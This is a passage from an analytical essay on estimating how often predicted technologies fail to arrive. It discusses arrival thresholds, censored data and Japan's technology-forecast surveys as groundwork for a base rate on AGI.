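Writing everything down did not end the arguments about what counted as arrival. When Brooks made his predictions about driverless taxis in 2018, he meant taxis that needed no human help. Brooks (2026), *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, relaxed this to allow remote workers to intervene, for his prediction that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. To his credit, the change made it harder for him to be right. But he had also predicted that a taxi service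 with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would come no earlier than 2032. He has written that Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, already had something that looked and felt like this in San Francisco, about eight years early. He hesitated to count it mainly because humans were still involved. Anyone compiling such a list who relaxes a threshold for one prediction has to relax it for every other prediction it affects, including this one.

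Keeping a dated copy of such lists is also useful. Brooks's original post gives 2022 as the earliest year for the first, restricted driverless-taxi service, while his later tables give 2021. The discrepancy doesn't matter here, but a one-year difference can determine whether a prediction counts as correct.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless cars passed the first threshold in 1987. Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van drive itself 20 kilometres on a public freeway at 90 kilometres an hour, with people inside but no hands on the controls. Thirty years later, Waymo began running cars with nobody in them on public roads in Phoenix.

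By late 2026, people in some US cities can pay for a ride in a driverless car. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that Waymo operates in 15 US cities. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses data from the state's regulator to report that Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September. So the technology is on sale and in regular use, at least in some cities. It isn't widely adopted, since the California figure comes to about 51,000 rides a day in a state of some 39 million people.

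It also doesn't have a large market by Funk's standard. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. Even if all that revenue came from taxis, a year at the same pace would bring in about $1.5 billion, well short of $10 billion. Given these losses, the division as a whole shows no sign yet of the profitable business Brooks was waiting for.

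The harder question is whether the taxis are driverless. Waymo's cars can call on remote staff, who might tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter, or about four per 100 rides and one per 200 miles. Brooks's 2018 standard ruled out any such help. A rater who judges by function will record an arrival, because the car takes passengers where they are going with no driver inside. Judging by function seems better for a prediction about taxis, because the service does what people wanted from it. But if the prediction was that machines would drive without any human help, Brooks's standard is correct and the technology has not arrived.

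### Flying cars and air taxis

Brooks defined a flying car as a vehicle that can go anywhere a car can, and that someone in office clothes with a few hours of training can fly for most of a 100-mile trip. Nothing on sale fits that definition. In March 2026, the head of one company told him it had sold six single-seat flying machines at $4 million each, but their pilots need many days of training and the machines can't drive on a road.

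Companies and journalists have shifted their attention from flying cars to air taxis, which are usually electric aircraft that take off and land vertically. A rater who counts air taxis as flying cars has changed the definition, so air taxis need their own entry in the list.

That entry is a borderline case. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reports that the US industry flew real routes that year but collected no fares, and that no air taxi of this type received a type certificate, the US aviation regulator's approval of a design. In October two electric aircraft retraced the route of the world's first airline in Florida (AIN, *Joby and Beta Kick Off Florida eIPP Flights*, 2026). One of them, from Beta Technologies, was an aeroplane that does not take off vertically, so whether its flight counts depends on how the technology is defined. In November the two leading US developers postponed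 their first passenger operations (Ryan, *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*, 2026).

That same month, Planetizen's *Passengers in New York, California lift off in air taxis* (2026) reported that two companies had received a special certificate for market surveys, which lets them carry passengers. The reports are probably compatible, since a company can take people up on a trial flight before it opens a commercial service. If a rater's threshold is carrying passengers, air taxis may have arrived in the United States in November 2026, but they haven't if the passengers must be paying.

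Kott and Perconti's rule would be more lenient still, because it counts even experimental use in any technologically developed country. In 2023, China's regulator certified EHang's pilotless two-seat air taxi, which therefore counts as having arrived under their rule, although it has barely started by a market test. Brooks recalls one published forecast that air taxis would bring in $1.5 billion worldwide in 2025, and he puts the actual revenue from flights that year at zero.

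### Supersonic airliners

The supersonic airliner arrived and then went away. Concorde first flew in 1969, and British Airways and Air France carried paying passengers on it from 1976 to 2003. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year in the late 1970s. No airline has flown passengers at supersonic speed since Concorde retired.

Concorde was built and went into service, but only 14 ever flew for airlines, and they served a few routes at prices most travellers couldn't pay. Someone in 1960 would have been right to predict that airliners would fly faster than sound, but wrong to predict that most long-distance passengers would travel that way, which they still don't.

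Here are the three cases together, with the first two judged on US services in late 2026 and driverless taxis judged by function:

| Threshold | Driverless taxis | Air taxis | Supersonic airliners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Qualified prototype | Passed | Not yet, without a type certificate | Passed |
| Product on sale | Passed | Not yet, as no one sells rides | Passed, later withdrawn |
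| Niche use | Passed | Not yet, trial flights only | Passed, later withdrawn |
| Wide adoption | Not yet | Not yet | Never reached |
| Market over $10 billion a year | Not yet | Not yet | Never reached |

The non-arrival rate for these three is 0% in the first row, 33% in the next three and 100% in the last two. Three hand-picked cases can't support a real estimate, but they show that the definition of arrival can move the rate from one extreme to the other even when nobody disputes what has been built.

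### Partial credit, withdrawal and niche use

An average of partial scores looks like a rate but is hard to interpret. If ten technologies each do half of what their predictors promised, the average score is 0.5, the same as if five had arrived completely and five not at all. Only in the second case do we know that five technologies are missing. Reporting the non-arrival rate twice is better, counting partial cases first as arrivals and then as non-arrivals. For Kott and Perconti's statements, the rate is 19% if half-true is enough and 27% if it isn't, with their average of 24% in between. Japan's long-running technology surveys similarly record full and partial realisation separately.

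Some predictions count as partly fulfilled only because they combine claims that could be listed separately. Kott and Perconti give the example of a technology that was expected to perform two functions but performs only one, because the military no longer wants the other. Separate entries for the two functions would describe this more clearly than a score of one half.

The compiler should record both the arrival date and the withdrawal date of a technology that was later withdrawn. A forecaster interested in permanent non-arrival wants to know whether the technology ever arrived, so Concorde still counts as an arrival after its withdrawal. Under this rule, the non-arrival rate remains an upper limit on permanent non-arrival. If only technologies in use today count as arrivals, the rate can rise when one is withdrawn.

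Space tourism shows how quickly a technology can become unavailable after it arrives. Virgin Galactic and Blue Origin have each taken more than 50 people on short flights to the edge of space. Virgin Galactic last flew its old vehicle in June 2024 and stopped to build new ones, and in January 2026 Blue Origin announced a two-year pause. A rater who checks for current service in mid-2026 will find none, and may record suborbital tourism as never having arrived, along with teleportation.

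A technology can remain in use after one company withdraws. General Motors closed its driverless-taxi business, Cruise, in December 2024, but Waymo kept its driverless taxis in service. Someone compiling a list who had used Cruise as the test case would have wrongly recorded the technology as withdrawn.

Niche use should count as an arrival if the predictor had that niche in mind. A bomb-disposal robot, for example, has fully arrived when bomb squads use it. If the predictor promised something for everyone, use by a few specialists is only a partial arrival. Where the text doesn't say who the users would be, the compiler can score the entry both ways, as with an unclear definition.

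### Matching the threshold to the question about AGI

The definition of AGI used here requires a working system that costs no more than a human doing the same tasks, regardless of how many people use it or how much money it earns. The best match among the six thresholds is therefore a qualified prototype with a cost condition added. A system that matched human workers at a thousand times their wages would count as a laboratory demonstration without being AGI. Requiring wide adoption or a large market could date AGI's arrival years too late, because laws, habits or a slow construction industry could delay both after the software existed.

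Other questions about AGI need other thresholds. Someone worried about what a dangerous system might do inside the company that built it should look at how often predicted technologies reach a working prototype, however expensive. An economist who wants to know whether AGI will ever transform the labour market should look at how often predicted technologies become widely used.

The two rates are connected:

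chance of never being widely adopted = chance of never being built + (chance of being built × chance that a built technology is never widely adopted)

If 20% of predicted technologies are never built, and 30% of those that are built never catch on, then 44% never reach wide adoption (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3). If a forecaster takes the 44% from a study of adoption and reports it as the chance that nobody ever builds AGI, the estimate is more than twice what it should be. Using the 20% for the labour-market question, which depends on adoption, makes that estimate less than half what it should be.

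The published figures also depend on what counts as arrival. Funk's 88% would be far too high as a starting point for the chance that AGI is never built, because it includes quantum cryptography and other technologies that people were already buying. Kott and Perconti's 24% comes closer to answering the right question, but their threshold has no cost condition, so it is too lenient for AGI as defined here. The forecaster has to decide how much human help to allow, and apply the same rule to AGI and to past cases. Waymo's taxis, for example, should count as driverless only if AGI may call on a person for 4 tasks in 100.

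## Separating "never" from "not yet"

Even with a clear definition and threshold, someone scoring a list in 2026 has to decide what to do with the technologies that haven't arrived. Some are late and others will never arrive, and often no one can tell yet which are which. Statisticians call these cases censored, meaning that the data end before anyone knows the outcome. For example, a patient who is still alive when a medical trial ends is censored, because the researchers know only that the patient survived at least that long.

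Censored cases are easy to mishandle. Counting them as permanent failures treats every late technology as one that will never come. If the compiler drops them instead, only arrivals remain, so the non-arrival rate is 0%, and the waits look too short because the slowest technologies are missing.

### A worked example

Suppose that 20% of predicted technologies never arrive and the rest arrive after an average of 40 years. Suppose also that the waits follow an exponential distribution, which means that a technology that is going to arrive has about a 1 in 40 chance of doing so each year, however long people have already waited. The share that has not arrived after t years is then:

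share not arrived = 0.2 + 0.8 × e^(−t/40)

The table compares this with a second model, in which every technology arrives eventually but the average wait is 55 years.

| Years since prediction | Not arrived, if 20% never do | Not arrived, if all do eventually | Share of the missing that never arrive, in the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 58% | 58% | 35% |
| 60 | 38% | 34% | 53% |
| 100 | 27% | 16% | 75% |
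| 200 | 21% | 3% | 97% |

If a compiler reported the 58% after 30 years as the chance that a technology will never arrive, the estimate would be almost three times too high under the first model, and the true chance would be zero under the second. The last column applies to technologies that people are still waiting for, such as AGI, but it depends entirely on the first model being right.

A modest sample isn't enough to tell which model is right. Their predictions differ by 4 percentage points after 60 years, while chance alone could move the result for a list of 100 technologies by up to 9 points either way. A compiler who checked once, after 60 years, would need about 1,000 technologies to have an 80% chance of telling the models apart with a conventional 5% significance test. If the check came after 100 years, about 110 would be enough.

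Those figures assume that the compiler already knows both average waits. In practice nobody does, and a single check of predictions that are all the same age can't show whether any of them will never arrive, however long the list is. Some average wait will always reproduce the result without any permanent failures. For example, 38% missing after 60 years also fits an average wait of 62 years with everything arriving in the end. The compiler needs results for at least two waiting times, like those from the repeated checks of Japan's technology surveys.

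### Whether the curve flattens

A survival curve for predicted technologies plots the share that have not yet arrived against the time since they were predicted. It starts at 100% and falls as technologies arrive. If some never arrive, the curve eventually levels off at their share rather than falling to zero.

Most lists mix old and new predictions, so the compiler can't just count how many are still missing. Suppose a list has 100 predictions from 1966 and 100 from 1996, and both groups follow the first model. By 2026, 38 of the older group and 58 of the newer group are still missing. The crude rate is 96 ÷ 200, or 48%, which mixes 60-year and 30-year waits. The Kaplan–Meier method, the standard way to draw a survival curve, uses each prediction for as long as someone has followed it. At 30 years, 58% of all 200 were missing. Of the 58 older predictions missing at 30 years, 38 (66%) were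 still missing at 60. Multiplying 58% by 66% gives 38% still missing after 60 years, which matches the first model.

Medical statisticians use "cure models" for diseases from which some patients recover for good. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, give the usual form:

S(t) = (1 − p) + p × S_u(t)

Here S(t) is the share of all cases that have not had the event by time t, p is the share that will eventually have it, and S_u(t) is the fraction of that eventual group that has not had it by time t. For technologies the event is arrival, so 1 − p is the share that never arrives. The worked example uses p = 0.8.

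The main illustration is a group of 261 leukaemia patients, for whom the event was death, relapse or a failure to reach remission. The longest follow-up was 7.3 years, but the last event came at 4.6 years, and the event-free survival curve levelled off at about 33%. When the same data were cut off at one year, the curve was still falling.

Yuen and Musta (2024) warn in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* that judging a plateau by eye can overestimate the share of cases that will never have the event. One formal test compares the event-free period at the end of the data with an equally long period before the last event. The leukaemia patients had no events in the final 2.7 years but 19 in the 2.7 years before that. The test requires at least ten, so few events were probably still to come.

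Another check divides the share of eventual events still outstanding, S_u(t), by the share of all cases still open, S(t). Mudunkotuwa and colleagues recommend a ratio below 0.05, a threshold they take from earlier work. The ratio for the leukaemia data is 0.006. In the worked example, it is 0.82 after 30 years, 0.59 after 60 and 0.31 after 100. It falls below 0.05 only after about 183 years, so a compiler working in 2026 would need predictions from 1843 or earlier.

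Yuen and Musta's own standard is no easier to meet. They consider follow-up long enough when only a small share of the eventual events, such as 1%, has yet to happen, which takes 184 years in the worked example. Even if that share is raised to 5%, it takes 120 years. Wise's predictions from 1890 to 1940 are now between 86 and 136 years old, so scoring them again would help more than collecting a new list from the 1990s.

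Fitting a cure model to a more recent list gives an earlier but unreliable estimate. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite a study of six cancer trials, each analysed at two follow-up times. The cure models' early estimates of average survival sometimes differed meaningfully from the later ones, and the direction of the difference was unpredictable.

Data collection can also create or hide a plateau. In a transplant study of 48 patients, active monitoring ended after one year. The first year's data supported a cure model, but the conclusion reversed when Mudunkotuwa and colleagues included the later, more passive follow-up. Hardly anyone actively monitors old technology predictions. If a dull one comes true and nobody records it, the curve stays too high and may look flat.

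No amount of data can distinguish "never" from "extremely late". If the 20% in the worked example arrived after an average of 1,000 years instead of never, the share missing after a century would be 25% rather than 27%. For most purposes this doesn't matter, since someone forecasting the next hundred years can treat both as non-arrivals.

### Lists of technologies that people still await

Many lists, including ASME's, begin with the question of what people are still waiting for. Such a list over-represents long waits even if nobody forgets anything.

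Suppose that every year people make one prediction that takes 20 years to come true and one that takes 80. From year 80 on, the list of open predictions always holds 20 of the first kind and 80 of the second. The 80-year predictions are half of all predictions made but 80% of the open list. The average wait is 50 years for all predictions and 68 years for those on the list.

*On the incidence-prevalence relation and length-biased sampling* (Addona, Asgharian and Wolfson, 2008) applies the same relation to dementia. If new cases appear at a steady rate, the number of people who have a disease at any moment equals the number who develop it each year multiplied by how many years it lasts on average. A sample of people who currently have the disease therefore overrepresents long-lasting cases, which statisticians call length bias. *Size bias for one and all* (2013) gives an example from textile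 testing, where pincers that pull fibres out of a sample tend to miss the short ones.

The general formula, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-based methods for length-biased survival data*, apply to cancer patients, is:

share of the open list with wait t = t × (share of all predictions with wait t) ÷ average wait

For the 80-year predictions, this is 80 × 0.5 ÷ 50, or 80%. The formula holds only if predictions are made at a steady rate. If most of them date from a burst of optimism in the 1960s, the open list will have a different mix.

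Technologies that never arrive accumulate fastest on a list of open predictions because they never leave it. Suppose people make ten predictions a year for a century and the first model holds. Of the 1,000 predictions, about 494 are still open, and 200 of these will never come true. Permanent failures are 40% of the open list but 20% of everything predicted. A complete list of predictions from some past period avoids this distortion.

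A list of successes has the opposite bias. In the first model, the technologies that arrive within 60 years take 23 years on average, while the average for all those that ever arrive is 40. A forecaster who uses such a list to estimate how long technologies usually take will give up on the late ones too early.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, avoided both biases by publishing their list in advance. Their 1967 book *The Year 2000* named 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely in the last third of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate them independently on a five-point scale:

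1. "Bingo": a remarkable prediction that came true.
2. "Okay": a good prediction that came true.
3. "Not Yet": something that might still happen.
4. "Oops": just wrong.
5. "What?": short for "What were they thinking?"

*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, the threshold for counting as accurate. Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, graded the same list himself and found that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% were close.

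How to interpret the other 55% depends on the question. If the question is how well Kahn and Wiener forecast, "Not Yet" is a miss, because they gave a deadline. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates that these innovations would very likely come by 2000. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, which seems right even though the book is ambiguous about the extent to which they were trying to predict.

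A technology marked "Not Yet" may still arrive, so the 55% is only an upper limit on the share that never will. After just 33 years, the length of the follow-up, 55% of technologies are still missing both in the model where 20% never arrive and in the model where all of them eventually do. Albright's headline result therefore can't show whether the share that never arrives is 55%, 20% or zero.

At least one of the open predictions seems to have come true since. The list included relatively effective appetite and weight control, and US regulators approved the drug semaglutide for weight loss in 2021, 54 years after the prediction.

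The ratings are also difficult to average because their numbers only show order. The step from "Okay" to "Not Yet" isn't necessarily the same size as the step from "Oops" to "What?". Suppose four raters choose "Bingo" and four choose "Not Yet". The average is 2, so the forecast counts as accurate although half the panel thinks it hasn't come true. If six choose "Okay" and two choose "Not Yet", the average is 2.25, so the forecast doesn't count as accurate although three-quarters of the panel thinks it has come true. Four votes for "Bingo" and four for "What?" average 3, which is the score for "Not Yet" although nobody chose it. Muehlhauser acknowledges the problem and guesses that it wouldn't change the overall picture much, but he couldn't check because he didn't have the individual ratings.

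The scale also combines several judgements. Ratings 1 and 2 differ in how impressive the prediction was, and only the line between 2 and 3 concerns whether the technology has arrived. Choosing between 3 and 4 requires a rater to forecast the future. Human hibernation, for example, received some of the worst ratings, but other mammals hibernate, so a rater who calls it wrong rather than late is predicting that it will never arrive. It would be better to ask whether the technology has arrived, and then separately what evidence there is that it never will.

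Albright also found that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. He attributes this to trends in capability and cost that were already visible in 1967. Combining fast and slow fields can make the share of technologies still missing seem to level off, even when all of them eventually arrive. If half the technologies on a list take an average of 10 years to arrive and half take 100, the share missing falls to 40% after 30 years but only to 28% after 60. A compiler with enough cases should draw a separate curve for each field.

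### Fusion power

Fusion was already on Palko's list of promises from around 1970, so people have waited at least 56 years. The chance that a technology still missing after that long will never arrive is about 50% in the first model and zero in the second. The wait alone doesn't show which model is right, and fusion isn't a randomly chosen example, since it is famous for being late.

Fusion power remains an open case in late 2026. *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (nuclear-news, 2026), which reproduces part of a *Financial Times* article, reports that no fusion experiment has yet produced more electricity than its facility consumes. One machine has passed an easier test, net fusion energy, in which the reaction releases more energy than went into the fuel. In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, written for the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems, Shankland (2026)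 expects the company's SPARC machine to be the next to pass it. Fusion has therefore already arrived if the criterion is net fusion energy, but the case stays open if the criterion is a power plant.

Fusion has not been abandoned, either. ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, installed the seventh of its core's nine modules in November, and the last two are due by the second quarter of 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The sixth went in almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Fusion start-ups raised a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Commonwealth Fusion Systems alone announced another $1 billion in July, according to Proctor's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* (2026). The money is good evidence that people are still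 trying to make fusion work, though only weak evidence that they will succeed, because investors can be wrong.

Forecasts conflict on when fusion plants will supply electricity. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) reports that the start-up Helion plans to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028. ITER's chief scientist, Alain Bécoulet, says that connecting a fusion plant to the grid "will never happen" within the next five to ten years. If Bécoulet is right, Helion will miss its deadline. But his "never" covers only those five to ten years, so a compiler of predictions should record it as a forecast of delay.

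### When to close a case

A long wait doesn't justify moving a technology from "not yet" to "never". Whoever compiles the list needs some other reason, and should write down in advance which reasons will count.

The best reason to say "never" instead of "not yet" is a physical limit, as with perpetual motion machines. But the limit has to rule out the predicted function, not just one way of achieving it. Newcomb's argument against flight and Rutherford's against atomic energy applied only to particular methods, and both technologies arrived by other methods.

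Abandonment is weaker evidence, because people can start again. After Babbage died, his biographer had good reason to close the case of the mechanical computer, because nobody was building one. The compiler should ask why people stopped. If they ran out of money or lacked a component, the case should stay open, because either may become available later. If they finished the research and found that the technology could not do the job at any plausible price, closing the case is more reasonable. The compiler might require thirty years without a serious project before closing a case, and reopen it if someone starts one.

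A better alternative can remove the reason to build a predicted technology, as cheap solar power on the ground did for orbiting cities. But if the alternative does what the predictor promised, as video calls did for Heinlein's picture telephone, the predicted technology counts as having arrived. A replaced technology therefore counts as "never" only when some essential part of the prediction is still missing and nobody wants that part any more.

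The compiler can then report open and closed cases separately. Suppose 45 of 100 technologies have arrived, 15 are closed for stated reasons and 40 are open. If the closures are right, the share that never arrives is between 15% and 55%. A survival curve may narrow that range if the list is old enough. Reporting only the 55% would treat all 40 open cases, including fusion, as if someone had shown they would never arrive.

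## One set of predictions scored under different rules

The Japanese government has surveyed experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1971. These surveys are unusually well suited to estimating a non-arrival rate, because selective recall can't have shaped lists published before anyone knew the outcomes, and because later panels have checked the results, several times for the first list. Even so, the first list's non-arrival rate ranges from 28% to 77%, depending on the scoring rules.

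### How the surveys work

The first survey contained 644 predictions, which the organisers call topics. The fifth, in 1991, contained 1,149 and was the first run by Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP). Experts identify and word the topics, as Cuhls explains in *Shaping the Future* (2016). A larger group, 2,482 people in the first survey, then estimates when each topic will come true. They answer the same questions twice and see a summary of everyone's answers before the second round. This is called the Delphi method.

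For 72 of the first survey's topics, at least 30% of respondents answered that the topic would never happen. NISTEP's *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997) reports that 81% of these topics had not come true even in part by 1996, and its figures imply about 37% for the other 572. A compiler who wants only technologies that experts believed in can leave out the 72 without selecting on outcomes, because that rule uses only answers from 1971.

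Each topic's wording determines what counts as arrival. Under the definitions in NISTEP's *The Fifth Technology Forecast Survey* (1992), "development" requires something like a first prototype, "practical use" requires a first usable example at an acceptable cost, and "widespread use" has its ordinary meaning. A fourth term, "elucidation", covers scientific explanations, which don't belong on a list of technologies.

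A topic counts as realised only if it comes true in Japan, unless its wording indicates otherwise. This is presumably why the 1996 raters listed exploring the Moon's surface in a crewed spacecraft as unrealised and gave a technological problem as the reason, although Americans had walked on the Moon before the first survey came out. AGI would count as having arrived wherever someone built it, so the Japanese rates of unrealised topics are somewhat too high for estimating whether it will ever arrive.

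Subcommittees of specialists judged the topics in 1996. In 2009, twelve panels with 135 members judged them and also wrote the topics for the next survey. Raters marked a topic "realised" if it had come true by the date of the check. They marked it "partially realised" if it combined several claims and only some had come true, if its wording was too vague to judge, or if part of what it required had happened. They marked everything else "unrealised".

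The middle category, partial realisation, can be very generous. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, lists 13 topics from the fifth survey that the 2009 panels thought had come true more than five years early, all of them only partially. They include tourist flights around the Earth, an interface connecting the brain directly to a computer, and AI that imitates the brain's thought processes. Even the top category has some odd entries. NISTEP's 1997 list of topics realised early includes "external fertilization, ectogenesis, or artificial womb", presumably because ordinary IVF was enough to count.

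### Results after about 20 years

| Survey | Fully realised | Partially realised | Unrealised | Not fully realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 28% | 36% | 36% | 72% |
| Second (1976) | 21% | 42% | 37% | 79% |
| Third (1982) | 20% | 51% | 29% | 80% |
| Fourth (1986) | 16% | 55% | 29% | 84% |
| Fifth (1991) | 10% | 58% | 32% | 90% |

The last two columns are both non-arrival rates. For the first survey, raters judged 147 of the 530 topics fully realised, 193 partially realised and 190 not realised. The non-arrival rate is 36% if partial realisation counts as arrival and 72% if it doesn't. For the fifth survey, the corresponding rates are 32% and 90%.

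The last three rows come from a chart in the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*. For the second survey, the chart shows 63% of topics as partially realised and 16% as unrealised. This conflicts with NISTEP's own table, which lists 114 topics as fully realised, 232 as partially realised and 203 as unrealised, out of 549. In NISTEP's table, the fully and partially realised topics together make up 63%, so the chart seems to count the fully realised topics twice. The table above uses NISTEP's counts.

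The unrealised share has no clear trend, but the fully realised share fell from 28% to 10%. The institute attributes this to an increase in predictions of widespread use, which are hard to judge and often end up in the middle category. But their share of topics rose only from 19% in the first survey to 27% in the fifth. Even if every extra one replaced a topic that would have been fully realised, that would explain only 8 of the 18 percentage points. The share of topics that the institute classes as short-term predictions changed much more, from 24% in the first survey to 2% in the fifth, and topics that experts expect soon tend to arrive sooner. Of the first survey's topics due by 1980, 14% were unrealised in 1996, compared with 65% of those due between 1991 and 1995.

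### Topics missing from the denominator

Raters scored only 530 of the first survey's 644 topics. According to a summary, NISTEP's *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey*, they scored topics due before 1991, plus any later ones that had already come true. A topic due in 1998 therefore counted only if it had arrived. This selection on the outcome makes the non-arrival rate too low.

The 2009 panels used the same kind of rule. The fifth survey had 46 life-science topics due after 2010, and Yokoo reports that 29 of them had come true at least in part by the end of 2009. The count included those 29 as successes and left out the other 17.

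This gap is easy to fix because the rule implies that the missing topics had not arrived. Adding the 114 back as unrealised raises the first survey's unrealised share from 36% to 47%. The next table makes the same correction for the later checks, using the 2009 percentages in NISTEP's *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010).

| Check | Topics scored | Unrealised, of those scored | Unrealised, of all 644 | Not fully realised, of those scored | Not fully realised, of all 644 |
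|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1991 | 530 | 36% | 47% | 72% | 77% |
| 1996 | 588 | 36% | 42% | 74% | 77% |
| 2009 | 615 | 28% | 31% | 65% | 66% |

The rate among scored topics was 36% in both 1991 and 1996, because more topics had come true but more failures had also come due and entered the count. Someone who looked only at those topics would think that nothing had arrived in between. On the full list, the rate fell by five points.

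The first two checks also show roughly how much raters disagree. The 1991 raters considered 40 information topics fully realised, and the 1996 raters only 36. In health the number fell from 21 to 16, and in social development from 23 to 20. Technologies that have been realised seldom cease to be, so the later raters almost certainly rejected at least 12 of those 84 verdicts, or 14%. The true number is probably higher, because topics newly judged realised would have offset some of the rejections in the totals. The 2009 check could not reveal such disagreements, because its panels kept every "realised" verdict from the previous check, in 2004, without reviewing it.

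### Whether the remaining topics will ever arrive

The 2009 panels judged that 72%, 69%, 74%, 69% and 69% of the scored topics from the first to fifth surveys, respectively, had been fully or partly realised. Yokoo notes that about 30% were unrealised in each survey, regardless of its age, and infers that these topics are impossible within a few decades or have become obsolete.

The full lists don't support that inference. The first survey's unrealised share fell from 47% in 1991 to 31% in 2009, so about a third of the topics unrealised in 1991 had been at least partly realised by 2009. The second survey's share fell from 47% in 1996 to about 32% in 2009. The surveys have similar unrealised shares, about 30%, partly because raters leave out topics that are neither due nor realised, and recent surveys have more of those.

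The three checks also cannot show how many topics will never arrive. The survival model from earlier fits the unrealised shares of 47%, 42% and 31% to within about a percentage point if 22% of topics never arrive and the rest take 18 years on average. A model in which every topic eventually arrives, with an average wait of 12 years for half of them and 70 years for the other half, fits within the same margin.

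The most recent large check, the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022), covered 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys. Researchers looked for press releases and news reports, then polled experts about topics this evidence did not settle. Specialists in each field made the final judgments. About 70% of the topics had come true at least in part. The 1,596 topics include 147 from the fifth survey that were checked only because an earlier panel had found them unrealised. Without them, the share would be between 67% and 77%, depending on how many of the 147 had since come true.

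### Why topics did not arrive

Raters also recorded why topics had failed to come true. They blamed technical problems most often. According to Yokoo, they did so for more than 75% of the unrealised topics in medicine. Cost mattered more in energy, transport and space. In the first two surveys, which had more topics about society, raters named social obstacles or a lack of demand relatively often.

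The remaining reason, that an alternative had appeared, was given mostly for topics in computing and communications, and some of those topics look like arrivals. One was an international network that would use ISDN, a standard for digital telephone lines, to connect Japan automatically to almost every country. The panels marked it unrealised, although the internet serves the same function. Another was car navigation with an optical-fibre gyrocompass, and drivers now navigate by satellite. Counting such topics as arrivals would lower the rate of unrealised topics.

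Cuhls objects to counting how many predictions came true, because the surveys exist to help Japan choose what to develop. If officials read a prediction and stop supporting the technology, the survey has served its purpose. This is a good objection to using the counts to grade the forecasters. It matters less for a non-arrival rate, because a technology that officials dropped still failed to arrive. But official support can also help a prediction come true. Cuhls reports that in 1972 government ministries used the survey results to steer companies towards the fax machine. A technology with that backing was more likely to arrive than most technologies predicted in a magazine.

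### The combined estimate

The 2009 check of all 644 topics is the best starting point because it has the longest follow-up and omits no topics. Its two rates, 31% and 66%, were observed, but every other figure in the next table depends on an assumption. Two rows assume that half of the topics that had not arrived by 2009 arrive later. The last two columns use the recall formula to give the rates people would find if they rebuilt the list from memory and were three times as likely to remember failures as successes, or the reverse.

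| What counts as arrival | Later arrivals | Full list | Failures remembered more | Successes remembered more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial or full realisation | Not considered | 31% (data) | 57% | 13% |
| Partial or full realisation | Half of those missing | 16% | 36% | 6% |
| Full realisation only | Not considered | 66% (data) | 85% | 39% |
| Full realisation only | Half of those missing | 33% | 60% | 14% |

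With the full list, the rate runs from 16% to 66%. Selective recall widens that to between 6% and 85%.

The arrival criterion matters most to someone who has the list, because changing it moves the 2009 rate by 35 points. Assuming that half the missing topics arrive later lowers the rate by 15 points under the lenient criterion and 33 under the strict one. Selective recall has a larger effect, since the two extremes it produces from the 31% rate are 44 points apart, but it affects only people who work from memory. Its factor of three is also invented, whereas the two arrival criteria come from the raters' verdicts.

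The assumption that half of the missing topics will eventually arrive is also a guess. About a third of the topics missing in 1991 had arrived by 2009 under the lenient criterion, which makes half plausible, but only about one in seven had arrived under the strict criterion, which makes half look optimistic.

### Reporting the result

A compiler should publish both 31% and 66%, not their average, and say which one suits the question. The same applies to the choice between scored topics and all topics. Readers need to see every defensible combination, as in the table of the three checks, with assumed figures separated from the data.

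The Japanese raters gave one joint verdict per topic, so nobody can calculate Cohen's kappa from the published counts. Later raters rejected 14% of the verdicts, which gives a rough idea of how much raters disagree. If the same proportion of the full realisations counted in 2009 failed a second review, the strict failure rate would be 71% instead of 66%.

The compiler can then add a statistical interval to each rate. If the 644 topics were a random sample of similar predictions, the 95% intervals would be about 27% to 35% for the lenient rate and 62% to 70% for the strict one. These are too narrow, because topics in the same field tend to succeed or fail together. In 1996, 18 of the first survey's 24 scored energy topics were unrealised, but none of its 12 topics about the medical care system were. Treating the survey's 27 fields as the sample, rather than its 588 scored topics, widens the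 interval around that year's lenient rate of 36% from 32% to 40% to 29% to 43%. Even the wider interval is far below 74%, the strict rate for the same topics in the same year, because it accounts for chance but not for the choice of rules.

A short report on the first survey could read: "By 2009, 38 years after the survey, 31% of its 644 topics had not even partly come true in Japan, and 66% had not fully come true. Each figure has a margin of error from chance alone of at least 4 percentage points. Raters disagreed about at least one in seven of the full realisations we could compare. We don't know how many of the remaining topics will never come true."

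## Reference classes that forecasters have used for AGI

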